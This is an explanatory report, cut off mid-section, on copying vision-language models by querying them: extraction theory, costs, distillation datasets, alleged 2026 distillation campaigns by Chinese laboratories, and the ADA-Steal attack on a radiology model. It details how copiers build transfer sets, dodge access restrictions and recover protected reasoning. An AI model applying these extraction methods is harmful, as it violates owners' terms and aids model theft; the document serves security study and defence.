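# Copying vision-language models by querying them, and the risks that follow

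## What vision-language models are and what it means to copy one by querying it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input. Some VLMs reply in text. For example, a user can upload a photograph of a receipt, ask for the total and get a sentence back. Others return vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program can compare, for instance to find the photographs that best match a caption. Companies that sell access to such models usually keep the weights (the numbers a model learns during training) on their own servers. Their customers have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see what happens in between.

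Someone who can only query a model and read its answers, which is called black-box access, can still copy it to some extent. They can train a second model on the answers, and well-chosen queries can sometimes reveal weights or design settings that the owner keeps private. Researchers call this extraction, or model stealing, and they call the model under attack the victim. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between theft, where the attacker wants the product without the cost of developing it, and reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a stand-in for preparing a later attack. That attack might use adversarial images, which are pictures altered to make a model make errors.

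Most extraction experiments used image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, or text-only language models. Far fewer used VLMs, so it matters which kind of model a given result comes from.

### From pixels to words

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a modern VLM into a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model, and a connection that lets the language model use those vectors. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models follow this design, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives enough detail to trace one image through it. An example input would be an 896-by-896-pixel colour photograph with the question "What is on the table?"

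The encoder cuts the photograph into a 56 × 56 grid of 3,136 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 768 numbers. The encoder multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds information about the patch's position in the grid. The vectors pass through a stack of transformer layers, where an operation called self-attention mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of brown wood also carries information about the plate beside it.

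The vectors then pass through the connection, a small two-layer network that compresses each block of 2 × 2 vectors into one vector of the same length as those the language model uses for words. *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for VLMs, reports 784 compressed vectors for an image of this size.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. The 784 "visual tokens" join the tokens of the question in a single sequence, and the language model writes its reply one token at a time. If v stands for the visual tokens, u for the question and t₁, …, tₙ for the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

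p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, u) = p(t₁ | v, u) × p(t₂ | v, u, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | v, u, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats.

Other models differ in the details. Google's Gemma 3 cuts the same 896-pixel image into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A few recent models don't use the output of a separate encoder. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that in one of them, Gemma 4 12B, the early and middle layers do the encoder's job.

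### Models that return vectors

The best-known model of the other kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and both end in a vector of the same length, called an embedding. Training shows the model a great many images with their captions. It pulls the embedding of each image towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from the captions of other images, hence the name "contrastive". Afterwards a program can score how well any image fits any text by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

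s(image, text) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a is the image's embedding and b the text's. To sort photographs of pets, one embeds "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and takes whichever lies nearer. The embedding is short compared with the image. In the version of SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP from Google, that *VLM-PAR* (2025) used to recognise pedestrians' clothing, the encoder cuts an image into 196 patches and returns 768 numbers for the whole of it.

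The two kinds are related, since some models of one kind use a vision encoder taken from the other. Alibaba started Qwen3-VL's vision encoder from published SigLIP 2 weights and trained it further, and Gemma 3 also uses a SigLIP encoder.

### The copying problem

Write M for the victim and x for a query, which for a VLM usually means an image with a prompt. Price, rate limits and the risk of discovery hold the copier to some number N of queries, the query budget. Sending them yields a transfer set of queries and answers:

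D = {(x₁, M(x₁)), …, (x_N, M(x_N))}

The copier then trains a model M′ whose answers on that set come as close as possible to the victim's:

M′ = argmin_f Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), M(xᵢ))

Here f ranges over the models that the copier could train, and the loss L is a number that grows as two answers differ more. For text, L is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gives to the victim's words; for embeddings, it can be a distance. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in this form for text-only models. For images, only the contents of x change.

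The formula doesn't include the true answers, so if the victim labels a wolf as a dog, the copy learns to do the same. According to *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), the attacker chooses the queries and runs the training, while the owner controls only the victim and the responses it releases.

The study of this problem goes back to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained simple models in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services, then extracted them through the services' ordinary application programming interfaces (APIs), which customers' programs use to query a model. One model on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, moved on to large image classifiers,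 on which the 2016 method did no better than chance in their experiments. Their attacker did not know the victim model's training data, its architecture or even what its labels meant, but still made a working copy by querying it with random images from an unrelated collection. They also made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis API for as little as $30. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) points out that the attacker begins with a public network that others have already trained on images. Later work turned to language models, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces that line up to 2024, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of production language models by querying them.

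### What a query gives away

How much a copier learns from one query depends on what the interface returns. Tramèr and colleagues' simplest case shows why. Logistic regression, a basic classifier, takes d input numbers x and returns a confidence value

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

with d unknown weights w and one unknown constant β. Rearranging gives ln(f(x) / (1 − f(x))) = w·x + β, which is a linear equation. So d + 1 random queries supply d + 1 equations, and ordinary algebra almost always recovers the entire model. If the service returns only the label, each query tells the attacker just which side of the boundary x lies on. For the multiclass and neural-network models that Tramèr and colleagues tried, attacks on labels alone needed up to 100 times more queries.

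Nobody copies a VLM by solving d + 1 equations, but it is reasonable to expect that richer outputs make copying easier here too. An interface that returns only text shows which token the model picked at each position. The word "cat" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.99 or of 0.51, with "dog" a close second. An interface that also returns token probabilities separates those cases, and the copy can train on the probabilities as well as the chosen tokens. An embedding interface returns hundreds of numbers for each image directly from the encoder, without passing them through a language model.

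Seeing more of a model's output does not always make a copy much better. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier that its owner had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They queried it with about 130,000 images and scored each copy by how often the right label was among its first five guesses. For one of the two architectures they tried, a copy trained on the original model's probabilities for all 1,000 labels scored 82.7%, and one trained on only the five highest probabilities scored 83.0%. An owner therefore can't count on preventing copying by limiting the output to the top few probabilities alone.

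### Recovering the model or reproducing its behaviour

An attacker can't recover a model's exact weights from queries alone. In a ReLU network, a common type in which a neuron outputs zero for any negative input, doubling one neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer the same, so an attacker can't tell the two networks apart by querying them. The most an attacker can hope for is what Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence, a model that gives identical answers on all possible inputs. They came close to this for networks with a single hidden layer by finding the exact inputs at which individual neurons switch on and using them to work out the weights. That attack needed the network's raw outputs as 64-bit numbers, whereas a VLM has many layers and its interface may return only text.

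Attackers therefore pursue one of two more limited goals. They try to recover particular facts about the victim model, such as some of its weights or the patch size of its encoder, or they train a copy that behaves similarly on the inputs they care about.

Two measures apply to a copy of that second sort. Accuracy compares its answers with the truth, and fidelity compares them with the victim's answers, right or wrong. Suppose that a victim and two copies answer ten multiple-choice questions about photographs:

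| Question | Correct | Victim | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | C | C | D | C |
| 3 | B | B | B | B |
| 4 | D | D | D | D |
| 5 | A | A | A | A |
| 6 | B | B | B | B |
| 7 | C | C | C | C |
| 8 | D | D | D | A |
| 9 | B | C | B | C |
| 10 | A | D | A | D |
| **Accuracy** | | **80%** | **80%** | **70%** |
| **Fidelity** | | | **60%** | **90%** |

Copy 1 matches the victim's score, so it is the better product and the one a thief would take. But it gets different questions wrong and agrees with the victim on only six of the ten, the lowest agreement possible for two models that each get eight right. Copy 2 answers fewer questions correctly, but it repeats both of the victim's mistakes. Someone looking for inputs that fool the victim would probably prefer Copy 2, because a weakness found in it is more likely to exist in the victim too.

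The fidelity a copier can reach by training alone seems to be limited. Jagielski and colleagues gave the copier every advantage, including the victim's own training set, in copying a small classifier for pictures of clothing. The copies agreed with the victim on 93.4% of test pictures. Training starts from random weights and takes examples in random order, but matching both to the victim's raised agreement only to 93.7%. Without that matching, agreement was 67.1% on adversarial pictures and 60.2% on random noise. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless we know which inputs were used to measure it. For a VLM that writes sentences, measuring fidelity also requires a rule for when two answers count as the same, since "a brown dog" and "a dog with brown fur" are different strings with the same meaning.

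### The same procedure with and without permission

Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is a common technique called distillation. Developers use it to make a small model perform more like a large one, and Alibaba's report on Qwen3-VL lists distillation from stronger teachers as one stage of the model's training. Orekondy and colleagues treat distillation as a special case of their formulation of model copying, where the copier already knows the task and the data and can inspect the teacher's internals.

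A developer with permission to copy a model can often see inside it, but doesn't have to. A company may license another to train on its API's answers, and the licensee will then build a transfer set and minimise a loss exactly as a thief would. The difference is the owner's consent, which a query log does not necessarily record. This is part of why accusations of commercial copying are hard to settle, and Zhao and colleagues mention several that are contested.

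### What images add

Images greatly enlarge the space of possible queries. A 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 10⁹⁰ forms. A small colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Jagielski and colleagues prove that such a large input space can make exact copying impractical in the worst case. A network can behave unusually on such a small fraction of inputs that finding them takes about 256ᵏ queries for 8-bit pixels, where k grows with the network's width. At k = 10, that is more than 10²⁴ queries.

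A copier usually doesn't face the worst case, because natural photographs make up a tiny part of the space of possible images, and a copy that agrees with the victim model on them may be all a thief needs. The copier still has to find suitable images, which may be scarce for specialised subjects. Querying with natural photographs also leaves most of the space unexplored, including the slightly altered images that matter to an attacker.

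The encoder is also difficult to copy. A copier who receives only text sees the encoder's output after the language model has turned it into words, and many different encoders could lead to the same sentence. The image may also change before it reaches the encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes resizing each image so that both sides are multiples of 48 pixels. Google publishes that rule, but it does not disclose the architecture of its commercial Gemini models. Customers can set how many visual tokens Gemini uses for an image (280, 560 or 1,120, according to *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026)) without learning how the model produces them. A copier can start from a public encoder such as SigLIP 2 and hope that it resembles the hidden one. An interface that returns image embeddings leaves less to guess, because it gives the copier the encoder's final vector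 directly.

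## Training a copy on a model's answers about images

To copy a VLM that replies in text, the copier asks it about many images and then fine-tunes another VLM on the replies. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Researchers have done this openly since 2023, mostly to build research models that describe images better. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese companies of doing it secretly and on a far larger scale, although very little of what they have published concerns images.

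### Collecting the answers

The copier first chooses images. A general-purpose copy needs varied images, such as street scenes, charts, receipts and screenshots. Someone who wants to copy only one skill, such as reading invoices, can use every query on invoices.

The next step is to choose what to ask about each image. "Describe this image in detail" returns a caption, a pointed question returns a short answer, and a request to work through the problem returns reasoning, from which the copy can often learn more. Suppose the image is a bar chart of yearly sales and the question is which year had the biggest rise. The copy learns almost nothing from the reply "2019", which it could have guessed. A reply that lists the height of every bar and calculates the change from each year to the next might be eighty tokens long, with many of them tied to something in the picture.

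The copier then removes refusals, duplicates and incomplete answers. A copier who knows the right answers can also remove the victim's mistakes, but whether this helps depends on the purpose. If the victim gets 10,000 of 100,000 questions wrong, a thief is better off training on the other 90,000, while someone preparing an attack would keep all 100,000.

### The loss, token by token

Training adjusts the copy's weights, written θ, so that the victim's replies become more probable. For example i, let vᵢ be the visual tokens that the copy computes from the image, uᵢ the question, and tᵢ₁, tᵢ₂, … the victim's reply, cut into the copy's own tokens. If the transfer set has T reply tokens in all, the usual loss is the average cross-entropy:

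L(θ) = −(1/T) Σᵢ Σⱼ log p_θ(tᵢⱼ | vᵢ, uᵢ, tᵢ₁, …, tᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)

Only the words of the reply count towards the training loss. The copy predicts each one from the image, the question and the victim's preceding words, even where it would have written different ones.

Suppose the victim's reply is three tokens long and the copy gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.84. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.17. The copy computes its probabilities from scores that it gives to every token in its vocabulary. Leaving aside the division by T, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of the victim's token is p − 1, where p is the probability the copy gives that token. The slope is −0.8 for the second token and −0.2 for the third, so training pushes four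 times as hard on the second token, which had the lower probability.

### What is lost when only text comes back

If the interface returned the victim's probability q(k) for every possible token k, the copier could minimise −Σₖ q(k) log p_θ(k) at each position, where p_θ(k) is the copy's probability for the same token. If the interface returns only text, the copier has to use 1 in place of q(k) for the token that appeared and 0 for every other token.

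Repeating a query can recover some of the missing information if the interface samples words according to their probabilities. After m repeats, the share of replies that start with "cat" estimates the probability q of "cat" with a typical error of √(q(1 − q)/m). If q is 0.51, 100 repeats leave an error of about 0.05, which is too large to tell whether the victim model gives "cat" or "dog" the higher probability. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 2,500 repeats for one word about one image. Most copiers would probably do better to buy answers about 2,500 new images.

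A text reply also can't carry much detail about the image. A 300-token reply from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens holds at most about 5,200 bits, or 650 bytes, and the real figure is much lower because grammar makes many words predictable. An uncompressed 896-by-896 colour photograph takes up 2.4 million bytes.

Some providers also withhold the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI calls this "protected reasoning" in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) and warns that extracting it can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. In the bar-chart example, this reasoning would be the eighty tokens that the copier wants but doesn't receive.

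### Why the starting model matters

A hundred thousand captions are far too few to teach a network to interpret images from scratch. The copier therefore starts from an open VLM, or joins a public encoder to a public language model, and the copy inherits their limits. If the encoder shrinks every image until small print is illegible, fine-tuning on the victim's transcriptions of small print won't teach the copy to read it. The loss still falls when the copy produces plausible text, so the copy may learn to invent text it can't read.

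The copier must also decide which parts of the copy to train. Freezing the encoder takes less compute and preserves its existing abilities, but training on the victim's answers can then change only how the language model uses the encoder's vectors.

The starting model also makes it harder to tell how much was copied. If a copy scores 70% on a test and the starting model scored 68% before training on the victim's answers, the score rose by only two points. Without the earlier score, readers can't tell how much of the copy's performance came from the victim. Some of the starting model's ability may also come from the victim, if its developers trained it on answers from the victim's company.

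### What the answers cost

If each request takes a input tokens and b output tokens, at prices P_in and P_out per token, then N requests cost

C = N (a P_in + b P_out)

Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If each image with its question takes 1,000 input tokens and each reply takes 300 output tokens, 100,000 images would cost $400 for input and $600 for output, or one cent per image. Both token counts are reasonable guesses. For comparison with the input count, Qwen3-VL turns an 896-by-896 image into 784 visual tokens.

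Copying costs more when the replies are longer or when the target is a computer-use agent, a model that operates a computer by reading screenshots and choosing where to click and what to type. Such an agent needs a new screenshot after every action. Suppose a task takes 50 actions of 100 output tokens each, and each request includes the new screenshot and all the earlier ones, at 1,000 tokens apiece. The screenshots for one task then use 1,275,000 input tokens.

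| Transfer set (token counts assumed) | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 images, replies of 300 tokens | $400 | $600 | $1,000 |
| 100,000 images, worked reasoning of 3,000 tokens | $400 | $6,000 | $6,400 |
| 10,000 computer tasks of 50 actions | $51,000 | $1,000 | $52,000 |

These sums leave out the cost of the images, discarded replies, staff and computing time for fine-tuning. They also ignore many providers' discounts on repeated input, which would make the computer tasks cheaper. Even so, the answers themselves are cheap compared with human descriptions. If a person took 75 seconds to describe each image aloud, 100,000 images would take about 2,080 hours and cost around $31,000 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour.

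### Two datasets built from GPT-4's answers

The best-known early example is LLaVA, an open VLM that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its teacher was a text-only version of GPT-4, which never received the images. Liu and colleagues gave it captions that people had written for each photograph, along with a list of the objects in it and the coordinates of a box around each one. GPT-4 used these to write questions and answers as if it were looking at the picture. It produced about 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that required reasoning.

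Liu and colleagues built the student, LLaVA, by connecting a CLIP encoder to Vicuna, an open language model. They trained the connection first, then the connection and Vicuna together, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. Vicuna's developers had already fine-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so LLaVA learned from OpenAI's output both through Vicuna and through its own training data.

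On a set of test questions about images, LLaVA scored 85.1% as high as text-only GPT-4, which was given written descriptions of the same images. GPT-4 also graded the answers, so a student trained to write like GPT-4 may have had an advantage. The experiment still shows that a copier can improve a VLM using only text from a teacher. LLaVA's vision encoder came from CLIP, and it learned much of how it describes images from GPT-4.

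*ShareGPT4V* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) is closer to copying a VLM. It collected 100,000 detailed captions from GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and trained a captioning model on them. This model copied only GPT-4V's captioning skill, and it was used in place of further queries to expand the collection to 1.2 million captions. At a cent per image, that would have saved about $11,000, but the captions it wrote contain whatever errors it added.

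Chen and colleagues also tested their captions by substituting them for an equal number of the detailed captions in the training data of three existing VLMs. The models' scores on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images, rose by 2.7, 1.3 and 1.5 points. The gains are modest, but better captions probably caused them, since the number of captions stayed the same.

### Doing without a proprietary teacher

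Other developers have avoided the outputs of proprietary VLMs, partly because researchers don't learn how to build a good VLM from scratch by distilling a closed model into an open one. For *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), Deitke, Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI asked people to describe images aloud for 60 to 90 seconds, because people tend to mention more when speaking than when typing. They then used a language model to clean up the transcripts. In the team's own comparison by human raters, the largest Molmo model ranked second, behind GPT-4o.

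The project's promise of "no proprietary VLM outputs" rules out answers that proprietary models gave after seeing images, but the project still used such models for one part of its data. Claude wrote code that draws charts and documents, and a small GPT-4o model wrote questions from the code without seeing the pictures. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 in a similar way.

Meta's Perception Language Model, which Cho, Madotto and colleagues presented in *PerceptionLM* (2025), uses no distillation from proprietary models. The team generated synthetic data with open models, found that detailed understanding of video was still missing, and filled that gap with 2.8 million human-labelled examples.

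These models show that a developer can build a competitive VLM without querying a proprietary one, but not which route gives the better model for the money, because Molmo, Perception Language Model and the distilled models also differ in their encoders, language models and amounts of data. A fair test would fix the starting model and the images and vary only the source of the answers. Chen and colleagues' swap comes close, but at least for LLaVA the replaced captions came from GPT-4, so it compared one OpenAI model with another.

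### The campaigns that AI companies and the US government allege

The projects above all disclosed where their data came from. In early 2026, the large American developers began publicly accusing others of trying to copy their models without permission. Google said that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests in a single campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, Computer Weekly reported. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

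In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, alleged "coordinated campaigns" to extract capabilities from American models, ASIS International reported. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies.

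In the same month, Anthropic raised its figures steeply in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its new list has seven laboratories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The government's advisory lists all of them except Xiaomi and SenseTime, and also includes StepFun. OpenAI published its post about protected reasoning on 30 September.

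According to these accounts, the accused companies evaded restrictions on who could use the services and from where.

| Accuser | Accused | Volume alleged | Capabilities named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, early 2026 (The Decoder) | Companies and researchers, unnamed | Over 100,000 requests | Reasoning |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers, alternatives to politically sensitive queries |
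| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer-use agents, computer vision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Agentic coding, tool use |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens | Include reasoning, software engineering, mathematics, writing, image creation |
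| Anthropic, September 2026 (Infobae) | Seven laboratories | Alibaba over 151 million exchanges, Moonshot over 23 million, DeepSeek over 12.1 million | Include reasoning traces |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People linked to Moonshot AI, for part of the activity | 16,000 requests at the July peak | Protected reasoning |

### How much of this concerns images

Moonshot's February entry is the only one that clearly involves a VLM's ability to interpret images. Anthropic lists "computer vision" and "computer-use agent development" among that campaign's targets, and a computer-use agent usually works from screenshots. But Anthropic gives only a total of 3.4 million exchanges for the whole campaign, so the share that contained an image is unknown. In summarizing what all three laboratories were after, Anthropic mentions agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, but not vision.

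The government's advisory mentions generating images, but its entries for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun don't mention interpreting images or using a computer from screenshots. It lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, two names for the same Google image generator, among the models Moonshot used, and it says that Alibaba wanted to improve "image/character creation".

A campaign that never sends an image could still improve a VLM. LLaVA's teacher received only text, and reasoning copied from Claude's answers to written problems could help a student reason about a chart once the student's encoder has processed it. It is hard to say how much of this reasoning ability transfers to images, and the accusers have published no measurements of it.

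### Reading the numbers

Even the smaller campaigns look useful when compared with the research datasets. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account are about as many as the examples in LLaVA's instruction data, and Moonshot's 3.4 million are 34 times the number of captions that Chen and colleagues collected from GPT-4V. But LLaVA was a small model with a lot to gain. A laboratory that trains its own large models starts with a much better model, so the same number of answers may improve it less.

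An exchange with a model may not be used as a training example. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot sent Claude nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers over ten days and presented the answers to them as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot could have kept the answers for training, but it first used them to serve customers. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to develop Alibaba's internal training infrastructure, which is ordinary programming help.

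Some exchanges may have contributed to training in another way. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. In that arrangement, the student writes its own answers, the victim scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The student can then learn from the victim's judgement without imitating its wording.

Anthropic's allegations against Alibaba grew quickly. Earlier in the year, it accused the company of 28.8 million interactions over six weeks, or nearly 700,000 a day, CyberScoop reported. It later alleged 151 million between May and July, which averages about 1.6 million a day if the campaign ran for all three months, with a peak of almost three million.

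The agencies claim more than Anthropic does about what distillation achieved. They call it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and say DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. The second claim depends on what counts as a cost. At one cent per exchange, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted in February would have cost $1,500. Even at a dollar each, they would have added less than 3% to DeepSeek's figure. The omitted cost is large only if it includes what the American companies spent on developing the teacher models. Testing the first claim would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the accused companies can do.

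### Who did it, and how anyone knows

Anthropic describes its evidence in more detail than the other accusers. It says that it attributed each February campaign with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and other traces, and that in some cases industry partners had observed the same actors. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Such a quick switch fits collecting training data better than running a product. But the post only describes the records, so outsiders can't check what they contain.

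Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. In the same post, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported, and warns that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This interest is a reason to want to see the evidence, though it doesn't make the attribution wrong.

OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July extraction attempts, but it wasn't sure whether all the activity was related. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company cited no technical evidence for Moonshot's involvement. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds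 that the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that OpenAI gave no success rate.

According to the government's advisory, DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. This can't be right as printed, because the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. The advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of V3, or combined several periods. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published for others to download and use.

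### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most closely examined accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. On 22 July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers who commented at the time pointed to the lack of evidence, and some also pointed to K3's technical innovations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it was "too early" to say whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

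One reason for doubting that K3 was distilled from Fable was the short time between their releases. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable on 1 July and Moonshot released a preview of K3 on 16 July, and that sceptics questioned whether 15 days were enough for large-scale distillation. Training a model of K3's size from scratch would take far longer than that, but a final round of fine-tuning is much shorter. The dates therefore make heavy reliance on Fable unlikely but don't rule out some use of it.

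In its September report, Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Infobae reports that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to distill Fable but gave up when the defences proved harder to get past than it had expected. If this is the case Anthropic means, its report doesn't support what the government says about Moonshot and Fable.

K3's responses provide some evidence that outsiders can check. Soon after its release, a screenshot circulated in which the model introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed its responses statistically and found that it introduced itself as Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A repeated pattern is better evidence than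 one screenshot, and it suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. It doesn't show how Moonshot got that text. Users have posted many conversations with Claude online, and a developer who collects web pages will pick some of them up. The name "Claude" also doesn't show whether the text came from Fable or an older model.

Outside researchers have also confirmed part of OpenAI's account, that the kind of extraction it describes was feasible in July. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated 10 August, showed that it had been possible to recover hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI acknowledged the weaknesses. The paper doesn't establish who was attempting such extraction or what they did with the results.

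There is even less public evidence about images. In these accounts, only two items, both in Anthropic's list of Moonshot's targets, connect a particular model's ability to interpret images with answers taken from Claude, GPT or Gemini.

### Whether it is wrong

The day after the advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The Foreign Ministry said that China's progress in AI came from "technological self-reliance". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

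Anthropic and the US agencies call distillation a legitimate and widely used method, and nobody in the dispute objects to it as such. Anthropic complains that the laboratories broke its terms of service and used Claude from places where it doesn't sell access. The Commerce Ministry replies that broad geographical restrictions are unfair and that the US government is protecting a monopoly. That reply has some force against the complaint about location but less against the complaint about copying, because Anthropic's terms forbid customers to replicate its models wherever they are.

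Critics at home say the American companies are in no position to complain. Thousands of authors accused Anthropic of downloading their books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models, and in September 2025 the company settled for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works (Fortune, 2026). The comparison weakens any argument that rests on a general principle against training on other people's work without asking, since the companies making that argument haven't followed the principle themselves. It has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

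The Commerce Ministry also accuses American companies of extensively distilling Chinese models. In at least one case, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using the same technique. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own servers and forbids customers to replicate the model.

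## Copying a radiology model without medical images

Some VLMs are specialised, such as a radiology model that takes a chest X-ray and writes the findings section of the radiology report. Copying such a model usually requires sending it medical images, and privacy rules keep most of those out of public collections. But ordinary photographs are plentiful, and the model will write a report on any image it receives.

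In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried to copy a radiology model using only non-medical photographs. Their method, ADA-Steal, alters the photographs so that the victim model's reports become more varied. The copy scored fairly close to the victim on two common measures of report quality. On another measure, given in the paper's appendix, it did about as badly as a text that repeats the word "The".

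### Why ordinary photographs teach so little

Unrelated images can work well for copying classifiers. Orekondy and colleagues used everyday photographs to copy a classifier for diabetic eye disease. A classifier has to choose among its labels for any image, so even its output for a photograph of a lorry gives the copier some information about the boundaries between labels.

Shen and colleagues found that their victim model's reports on non-medical images were simple and repetitive, and that few mentioned a disease. Suppose the victim responds to every photograph with "The heart size is normal. The lungs are clear." A copy trained on these reports can reach a training loss close to zero by memorising those two sentences and ignoring the image. It will then probably write the same two sentences for an X-ray of an enlarged heart.

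### How ADA-Steal works

Shen and colleagues assume the attacker has black-box access and sees only the text of the report. The attacker sends the same prompt every time, asking for a findings section, and changes only the image. The method repeats three steps until the query budget runs out.

The attacker sends photographs to the victim model M and fine-tunes a copy M′ on the reports M returns. The loss L(M′(X), Y*) is the usual cross-entropy between the copy's output for a photograph X and the victim's report Y*.

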